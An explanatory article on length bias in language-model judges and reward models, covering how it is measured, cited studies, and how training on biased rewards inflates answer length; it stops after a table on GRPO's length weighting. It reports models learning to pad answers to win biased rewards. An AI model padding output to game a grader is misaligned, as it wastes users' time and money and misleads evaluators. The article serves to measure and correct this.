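# Length Bias in LLM Evaluation and Token-Cost Multipliers as a Countermeasure

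## Judges, reward models and why answer length matters

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. It appears in the automatic grading of text from large language models. Developers use this grading to compare models and to train new ones, so length bias distorts the comparisons and trains models to write longer answers. One countermeasure is to lower an answer's score as its length increases.

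Developers count length in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. This is an average, and two models can split the same passage into tokens differently.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils in Denver. Here are three correct answers.

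- The short answer, about 30 tokens: "About 95 °C (203 °F). Denver is roughly 1,600 metres above sea level, and lower air pressure lowers the boiling point."
- The padded answer, about 120 tokens: "Great question! The boiling point of water is something many people wonder about, and it depends on where you are. Denver is roughly 1,600 metres above sea level. At that height the air pressure is lower, and lower air pressure lowers the boiling point. This means that water in Denver boils at a lower temperature than it does at sea level. In Denver, then, water boils at about 95 °C, which is 203 °F. To sum up, the boiling point of water in Denver is about 95 °C (203 °F)."
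- The fuller answer, also about 120 tokens: "About 95 °C (203 °F). Denver is roughly 1,600 metres above sea level, and lower air pressure lowers the boiling point, by about 1 °C for every 300 metres. Boiled food therefore cooks more slowly there: give pasta a few extra minutes and dried beans considerably longer, or use a pressure cooker, which raises the boiling point again. Turning up the heat does not help, since the water only boils away faster. A cooking thermometer dipped in boiling water there should read about 95 °C, not 100 °C."

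The padded and fuller answers are the same length, but only the fuller one contains information that the short answer lacks.

### Judges and win rates

A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. People use judges because they are much cheaper than human experts. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), each comparison cost between about 0.1 and 1.5 cents, depending on the judge. Judges also agree with people fairly well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

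Zheng and colleagues describe two basic set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and returns a score. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that single-answer grading can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids that growth, but its scores may drift if the judge model changes. In either set-up, the developer can also give the judge a reference solution, which helps most on mathematics.

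Pairwise verdicts add up to a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to a baseline's. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions. If the judge prefers the new model's answer on 483 of them, the win rate is 60%. A model that is exactly as good as the baseline should score 50%. In symbols, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, write the win rate of model *m* over baseline *b* as

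$$\text{WinRate}(m,b) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{Q_e(z_m \mid x) > Q_e(z_b \mid x)\}\right]$$

where *x* is an instruction, *z* an answer to it, and $Q_e$ the quality of the answer according to the evaluator *e*. The subscript matters. A win rate reports quality as one particular judge sees it, and if that judge likes length, the win rate goes up with length too.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

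A reward model does a similar job inside training. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Developers train it on preference data: pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that a person (or a judge) preferred. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

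$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The labels record which answer won, but not why. If the people who labelled the data tended to prefer longer answers, scoring longer answers higher fits the data, so the reward model learns that preference too.

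Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the model that writes the answers. The model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is the difference between its score and the expected score. The training algorithm adjusts the writing model's parameters so that a positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, while an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. Over many questions, the average reward rises, whether or not the answers improve in any other way.

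Algorithms differ mainly in how they set the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common in current work, takes it from the other answers to the same question. For a group of *G* answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the advantage of answer *i* as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

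that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take the three Denver answers and add a wrong one, "100 °C". The rewards below are invented. One set might come from a reward model with length bias, the other from a program that checks only the temperature.

| Answer | Biased reward model | Advantage | Automatic check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 5 | 0.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
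| Padded, correct | 6 | +0.53 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Fuller, correct | 7 | +1.07 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 2 | −1.60 | 0 | −1.73 |

Under the biased reward model, the padded answer has an advantage of +0.53, so training makes padding more likely. The short answer's reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero. If the two rewards were swapped, the short answer would have the +0.53 advantage instead. GRPO normally gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so "Great question!" is reinforced as much as "95 °C".

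Dividing by the standard deviation means that the advantages stay the same even if every gap between the rewards shrinks tenfold. When a group contains only correct answers of similar quality, a tiny bonus for length can therefore determine which of them training favours.

The automatic check in the table is an example of a verifiable reward, a training reward from a mechanical test such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the usual objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Padding doesn't raise the score, so the three correct answers tie. But the fuller answer also gets no credit for being more helpful, and the check can't be used for questions without a checkable answer, such as how to word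 a letter of condolence. Verifiable rewards don't keep answers short either. Li and colleagues describe length inflation, growth in length during training without a matching gain in quality, under both reward models and verifiable rewards.

### Three reasons a longer answer may score higher

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a sensible grader could prefer the fuller Denver answer to the short one, at least for someone about to cook. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out that more informative answers are usually longer.

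A longer answer may also look more thorough without being so. If a grader prefers a padded answer to a shorter one with the same content, the content cannot explain the choice. People show this bias too. According to Lambert, longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to users who are judging quickly, so models trained on the average preferences of many labellers become wordier.

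The extra text may instead be the working that made the answer correct. Asked the Denver question, a model that replies at once may give the sea-level figure of 100 °C. A model that first writes out the altitude, divides 1,600 by 300 and subtracts the result from 100 gets about 95 °C. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives a similar explanation: a model that answers in a single pass has no room to check its results or abandon a bad approach. A grader is right to prefer the correct answer in such cases, even if the working is long.

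Only the preference for text that merely looks thorough is length bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, supply a more exact test. They separate the true reward, meaning how good an answer really is, from the learned reward that stands in for it. A feature of an answer is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the question and the answer's other measured features are held fixed. Between the short and padded Denver answers the useful content is fixed and the length quadruples, so any extra credit for the padded answer is bias. (Even a tie is arguably generous, since the padded answer takes longer to read.)

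Real pairs of answers are rarely this clear-cut, and it is not always obvious what counts as useful. Someone who wanted only a number may find the advice about beans as annoying as the padding.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the reasons judges prefer longer answers by experiment. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. Answers pasted three times over, which added length but no information, lost to the originals. Answers prompted to be detailed beat the originals, which beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16% on AlpacaEval.

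They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. That is probably right about crude repetition, at least for this judge. But conditional entropy, their measure of information, reflects how unpredictable the text is given the instruction, not how much of it a reader needs, so some of that 20-point gain could still come from a bias towards answers that look thorough. One of their examples suggests this. When comparing answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge chose the verbose answer and people chose the concise one. Other judges behave differently, and Soumik found that some favour padded answers while one leans slightly against them.

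### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Readers often can't see the working that makes an answer correct. Many current models are reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before the answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens per response. Its API does not show them, but OpenAI bills them as output. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning but charges for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number shown.

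An answer therefore has two lengths: the visible text and the total output, including reasoning. Suppose one model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before giving the short Denver answer, while another writes the fuller answer without reasoning first. A judge usually sees only the visible answers, which are 30 and 120 tokens long, and if it has length bias, it will tend to favor the second. But the customer pays for 2,030 output tokens from the first model, about seventeen times as many as from the second. Correcting the judge for visible length doesn't reduce that cost. A penalty on total tokens addresses it, but also penalizes reasoning that may have made the answer correct. When an evaluation records a single figure called "length", readers can easily confuse the two.

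### Quality oracles, multipliers and penalty weights

A quality oracle is a trusted measure of quality that does not share the judge's length bias, such as a checked answer or an expert's rating. In practice, it stands in for what Lamparth and colleagues call the true reward.

A token-cost multiplier is a factor that scales a score down as token use rises. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a score of 7 becomes 5.6. Papers on training call this multiplicative reward shaping. The main alternative is an additive penalty, an amount subtracted according to token use, whatever the answer's quality. Lamparth and colleagues use one in their training experiments:

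$$\text{adjusted reward} = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much quality one is willing to give up to save tokens. With λ at 4, every 100 tokens lowers the reward by four points. People sometimes call λ a "multiplier" as well, since it multiplies the token count, but here "multiplier" always means the factor that scales the whole score.

A penalty that depends only on visible tokens applies the same factor or deduction to the padded and fuller Denver answers, because they are the same length. Only the quality score can rank one above the other, so the penalty has to be paired with a quality oracle.

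## How to test whether a judge favours longer answers

Judges differ in how they treat length, so evaluators need to test a judge before correcting it. The easiest test uses only the scores and answer lengths already logged during an evaluation. The others require either a trusted measure of answer quality or pairs of answers written specifically for them.

### Correlating scores with length

For a judge that scores answers, the test is the correlation between each answer's length and its score. For a judge that compares pairs of answers, the test is how often the longer answer wins, excluding ties. If length and judgment are unrelated, the correlation is zero and the longer answer wins half the time.

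Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested four judges for length bias in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and the judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The correlation between the length difference and the verdict was about 0.25.

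They then set each summary's target length at a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent the draft back to the model until it came within 10% of the target. The average length difference between the winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the correlation fell to 0.16.

Much of the original preference was therefore associated with length. But shortening a summary removes content as well as padding, and there were no human judgments of which summaries were better. Length can also depend on which model wrote the text. On first drafts, GPT-OSS-120b met the length target 60% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 7% of the time, so a judge that preferred one model's writing could produce a correlation with length.

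Comparing answers to the same question, and adjusting for which model wrote them, reduces the chance of mistaking other differences between answers for an effect of length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers, also adjusting for the judge and the answer's position. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. In simulated medical conversations of two to eight turns, the rank improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

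Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers. When the difference in length was large, it almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers did not call this bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

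That objection applies to every version of this test. A strong correlation is a reason to run the other tests, but a weak one doesn't rule out length bias, because the longer answers could happen to be worse, which would offset the judge's preference for length.

### The accuracy gap

With a quality oracle, one can ask whether the judge makes more mistakes when the better answer is the shorter one. Split the pairs by which answer is better, and subtract. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias this way:

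$$\text{accuracy gap} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{longer answer is better}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shorter answer is better})$$

A positive gap means the judge favours longer answers, and a negative gap means it favours shorter ones. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| | Pairs | Judge correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Shorter answer is better | 40 | 24 | 60% |

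The gap is +0.30. The judge chose the longer answer 70 times (54 correctly and 16 wrongly), although the longer answer was better in only 60 pairs. The judge's overall accuracy of 78% doesn't reveal this problem. On a test set where the longer answer was better in 90 of 100 pairs, the same judge would score 87%.

In 2023, Saito and colleagues introduced a measure that gives the same number by subtracting error rates instead of accuracies. Using a public set of human preferences between pairs of conversations, they found a gap of 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. When people had preferred the shorter conversation, both models tended to pick the longer one.

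More recent judges vary in direction. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, gave 20 judges pairs of worked solutions to questions about images. One solution reached the correct answer and the other didn't, and one was much longer. Twelve judges had a positive gap and eight a negative one. Four of them show the range:

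| Judge | Accuracy, correct solution longer | Accuracy, correct solution shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 33.5% | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 61.2% | +0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 60.6% | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.3% | 76.9% | −0.37 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have almost identical overall scores on the full benchmark, 50.4% and 50.0%, so a leaderboard would treat them as interchangeable. (Reward models can lean towards brevity too: four of the five in *One Bias After Another* (2026) did better on school maths problems when the correct solution was the concise one.)

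Chen and colleagues could check final answers against a key. When the oracle is a person, the gap is harder to interpret because people may favour length themselves, as they did in the data that Saito and colleagues used. The gap then measures only how much more the judge favours length than people do. Saito and colleagues accepted this because their judge was meant to replace human labellers.

The other reason is that noisy labels can create a gap where there is no bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the human labels are wrong at random in a fifth of the pairs. Of the 56 pairs labelled in favour of the longer answer, 48 are labelled correctly. Of the 44 labelled in favour of the shorter one, 32 are. A judge that is never wrong would therefore agree with 86% of the labels in the first group and 73% in the second, an apparent gap of +0.13. This effect disappears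 if the longer answer is truly better in half the pairs and the shorter answer in the other half, provided the labels are equally noisy in both halves.

The bias also changes with the size of the length difference, which a single gap doesn't show. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared how often twelve judges and human annotators chose the longer answer in the same 2,205 pairs, which covered seven languages. Ten of the judges chose it more often than people did, and the averages were 64.9% for judges and 60.2% for people. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. A test set containing only answers of similar length could therefore miss the bias.

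Finally, the gap doesn't show what the judge is reacting to. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* also split its pairs by which answer was more informative. GPT-4o rated informativeness without seeing the image or considering correctness. The accuracy gap was larger for informativeness than for length. With GPT-4o as judge on one benchmark, equalising the lengths only reduced the informativeness gap from 59.0 to 44.6 points. These judges favoured detail, including false detail, and length was partly a proxy for it.

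### Padded pairs

One test is to pad an answer without adding content, so that the longer version is no better, and ask the judge to compare it with the original. In an early form of this test from 2023, which Saito and colleagues describe, Zheng and colleagues lengthened list answers by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the repetitive list higher than the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

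Passing that test is weak evidence that a judge has no length bias. GPT-4 passed it, but had a large accuracy gap when Saito and colleagues compared its judgements with human preferences later the same year. Repeated list items are easy to spot, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues showed that a judge can reject pasted repetition and still favour answers written to be detailed.

Current versions have a language model write the padding. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, told it to lengthen an answer without adding information beyond the original's scope. (Asking a model for concise and verbose answers, as AlpacaEval's developers did, is easier but lets the content change as well.) The bias is then

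$$b = P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

with ties counted in the total. If a judge chooses the longer answer in 25 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 15, and calls 10 ties, the bias is 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20. The scale runs from −1 to +1. Zero can mean that the judge called every pair a tie, or that it chose at random, so the share of ties is worth reporting too.

Fifty pairs are not many. The standard error of *b* for *n* pairs is

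$$\sqrt{\frac{P(\text{prefers longer}) + P(\text{prefers shorter}) - b^2}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.12 in the example. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.44, so this judge might have no bias at all. With the same proportions in 400 pairs, the interval would be +0.11 to +0.29.

The order of the answers matters more than usual in this test, because a judge that sees little difference between two answers with the same content may choose by position. When Zarei and colleagues evened out the summaries' lengths and allowed no ties, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. If the padded answer always comes first, a preference for the first answer looks like length bias. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this, and allowing ties means the judge doesn't have to choose between equally good answers.

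### Truncated pairs

A judge with a negative score on padded pairs may be good at recognising filler, or it may just prefer short answers. An evaluator can tell these apart by cutting down a thorough answer so that the longer original is better, then counting how often the judge chooses the original.

| What the judge responds to | Bias on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
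| Length alone | Close to +1 | Close to 1 |
| Content, with no credit for filler | Zero or slightly negative | Close to 1 |
| Brevity alone | Close to −1 | Close to 0 |
| Neither (random choice) | Close to 0 | About 0.5 |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, so high accuracy on those pairs is informative only alongside the result on padded pairs.

### Soumik's study of five judges

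Soumik ran both tests on the same judges. For the expanded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, and then lengthened its answers without adding new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. For the truncated pairs, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of its length.

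A third set of pairs tested formatting. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. The formatting score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders.

| Judge | Length bias | Accuracy on truncated pairs | Formatting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.40 |
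| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but the test was easy. An answer that stops 40% of the way through often looks unfinished, and the complete version always came first. A necessary step missing from the middle would be harder to notice.

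Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding, but 50 pairs are too few to be sure about the other judges. If a judge rates few pairs as ties, the 95% margin is ±0.25 to ±0.28, so Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 can't be distinguished from zero unless it rated most pairs as ties. Soumik interprets the score as a preference for concise answers, which is possible, but confirming it would take more pairs.

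The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, which is the right way to count a preference for length.

The paper also contradicts itself. One of its main claims is that all models prefer concise answers, but its own length-aware figures in the table are positive for three of the five. The claim is probably left over from an earlier calculation that confused an answer's position with its length, which Soumik says inflated the original values.

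Changing the prompt turned the length bias of two judges from negative to positive. When they were told to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric, run with the answers in both orders, took Claude to +0.14. It also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on a general benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate overall but also more biased towards longer answers, and someone who tuned it on agreement alone wouldn't notice the added bias.

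### Formatting as a confounder

For every judge except Llama, formatting bias was larger than length bias. Two human annotators who reviewed 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The annotators agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which suggests that people had no consistent preference for either format, although two annotators are a small sample.

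Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so a judge that favours bullet points will appear to favour length in any test that doesn't hold formatting constant. This includes tests that compare an answer with a padded version of itself, if the model that wrote the padding also added headings. Converting both answers to plain text before judging, or giving both the same layout, prevents this.

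The effect of layout depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's formatting bias was +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions, meaning that it chose markdown every time, and zero on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Headings and lists may improve technical answers, so some of this preference could be justified, but a length test still needs to exclude its effect.

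### Judges released in 2026

Ye and colleagues used padding differently from Soumik. They took pairs in which one answer was better, padded the worse one, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. The rate ranged from 88.4% to 97.7% across six judges from 2024. It doesn't show whether the changed verdicts moved toward the longer answer, and some would have changed without padding, since a judge can contradict itself on an identical prompt.

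Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for the second problem by sending the original prompt twice:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{same verdict on repetition}) - P(\text{same verdict after padding})$$

Ye and colleagues reported that Qwen2's verdicts were 99.4% stable on repetition and 88.4% stable under padding, so this calculation gives 0.11 for Qwen2. Their figures for GPT-4o give 0.02.

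A test for length bias needs to pad the better answer as well as the worse one, in separate trials, because padding only one can miss a bias completely. For example, if a judge dislikes padding, adding it to the worse answer doesn't change the verdict, so the judge looks robust. Padding the better answer may make the judge switch to the worse one, which reveals the bias.

Lukassen and colleagues tested five current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) on 500 mathematics and science questions. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but when the better answer was padded, all five switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, which the paper defines as an excess reliably above 5 verdicts in 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they ran for comparison, still rewarded padding.

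So the effect of padding has reversed since 2023, at least for these five judges. It is less clear whether to call the new behaviour a bias. Both answers in each pair were correct, and one was better because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding probably made that answer less clear, so some of the switches may have been fair. No person checked the padded versions. The result also covers only padding. Mikhailov and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in content, and most of their judges, mainly models from 2024 and 2025, still chose the longer answer more often than people did.

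Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. Three of the eight showed the same bias when the better answer was padded. Cues such as a fake citation or an emotional tone often moved the probabilities by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. Such shifts matter when a judge's scores are used in training, so it is worth recording scores as well as winners.

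### Regressing the judge–human gap on length

For judges that give scores, subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer, and fit a line through the differences against length:

$$\text{judge score}_i - \text{human score}_i = a + \beta\,\ell_i + \text{error}_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer *i*, measured in standard deviations from the average. The slope β is the extra credit the judge gives for length beyond what people give. If the judge scores all answers higher or lower than people do, that difference goes into the constant *a* and doesn't affect β.

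Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 short written requests, scored from 0 to 5. The judge's scores rose relative to people's by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.32. The standard deviation was 9.5 words, so a request 19 words longer than another would gain nearly half a point more from the judge than from people.

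Kishore had built that bias into the data, so the figure is not evidence about real judges. But the example shows that the usual checks miss the bias. Repeated runs of each judge agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the combined judge score correlated 0.88 with the human average. By the standard benchmarks for automated scoring, this judge was as good as a trained rater.

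The regression, unlike a simple correlation with length, allows for long answers that really are better. In Kishore's data, length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judges' scores, and the slope reflects only the excess. Random errors in the human scores widen the interval but don't bias the slope.

A difference in scale between the judge's scores and human scores can look like length bias. Suppose a judge ranks answers exactly as people do but spreads its scores 20% wider. If human scores rise by 0.4 points per standard deviation of length, the judge's rise by 0.48, and regressing the difference on length gives a slope of 0.08 even though there is no length bias. Converting both sets of scores to the same spread first fixes this case, but it can also shrink a real bias, because length bias itself widens the spread of a judge's scores. It is safer to report the slope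 with and without this conversion. If the human raters also favour longer answers, subtracting their scores hides the bias they share with the judge.

### When judges differ in direction

A judge's length bias seems to vary with the task and the prompt, so a figure published for one test may not apply to another. GPT-4o had a slightly negative accuracy gap on image questions, almost no bias on Soumik's padded pairs, and a bias of +0.26 on those same pairs when the prompt asked for reasoning.

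The task can also reverse the direction of the bias. Qwen3-VL-4B strongly favoured the shorter of two worked solutions, but when Chen and colleagues offered it a bare correct answer and a long, wrong solution, it chose the correct answer only 3.5% of the time. Length may not be the only cause, because the questions were hard enough that every model that supplied solutions had failed them, and a bare answer also lacks reasoning. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison, the judges' excess preference for longer answers was 6.5 points when they judged which answer sounded more natural and 1.4 points when they judged which was more relevant. The excess was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, and about zero in Hindi and Yoruba once the researchers left out three judges that often failed to give a usable verdict.

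How the question is posed can also affect a judge's length preference. Saito and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries when it graded them one at a time, but much less so when it compared them in pairs.

Length bias therefore depends on the judge, the prompt and the task. A published figure for the same model is a reason to test, but it can't replace a test. The test should use answer pairs from the task at hand and the exact prompt that the evaluation will use, and it should be repeated whenever the prompt or the model changes. The model may change without an announcement, because, as Soumik notes, a name such as "gpt-4o" can point to different versions over time.

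Averaging several judges doesn't solve the problem either. Llama 3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4 together would have had a bias of about +0.16 on Soumik's padded pairs, and the bias of any other panel depends on which judges it includes. A correction for one judge also can't be reused for another. A length penalty large enough to offset Llama's preference would penalise padding twice if applied to a judge that already marks it down.

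## How length bias enters training rewards and how reward models are corrected

Like a biased judge, a reward model that favors length gives misleading scores, but it also makes the model it trains write longer answers. The bias usually starts in the preference data.

### From preference data to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the role of length from preference data through reward models to the final trained model, using three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one when prompted to be helpful and the other when prompted to be unhelpful. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with Proximal Policy Optimization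 (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

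In the WebGPT data, the longer answer wins only 55.7% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model based only on which answer is longer would fit this data best by scoring the longer answer 0.23 points higher. Yet the correlation between reward and length reached 0.72.

Reward models probably learn to favour length because it is easier to learn than quality. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people's choices in only 61.5% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through training and found that the two scores in most pairs stayed close together. When the scores differed clearly, the reward model mostly favoured the longer answer, even when people had preferred the shorter one. One model's answers to the same question also tend to be similar in quality, so a small bonus for length can explain much of the difference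 between their scores.

Training then raised the reward largely by lengthening the answers. To measure this, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but only 0.02 within bins. That estimate is rough because the answers lengthened so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain was not due to length.

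### A reward based on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{tokens}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has *L* tokens and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. *L* was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language-model judges compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

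| Source of answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have had length bias, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than the formula did, with little or no improvement.

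The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model learned to lengthen its answers with more description. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT and RLCD answers grew to more than 160 tokens and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons, respectively. The experiment shows that the model learned little from these 2023 reward models that it couldn't have learned from a reward based on word count, but not that the improvement was all padding.

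Much larger reward models can have the same effect. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of questions with checkable answers and open-ended requests, using a reward model with 72 billion parameters to score the open-ended ones. In early runs, the answers to those requests kept getting longer without any substantial reasoning before them, so the researchers added a length penalty.

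### Why answers also lengthen under verifiable rewards

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards, wrote longer and longer responses throughout training. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason.

Longer answers are partly justified, because extra reasoning can raise the chance of a correct answer. If a model checks its working in half of its attempts at a question, and is right 60% of the time when it checks and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its average reward is 0.5. Checked answers score 0.1 above that on average and unchecked answers 0.1 below, so training makes checking more common, which makes answers longer.

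The other cause is a flaw in the training loss. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weakens the signal on each token of a long answer:

$$\text{weight per token} = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer *i* and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. In a group of two correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1:

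| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.00500 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.00500 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −1 | −0.00125 |

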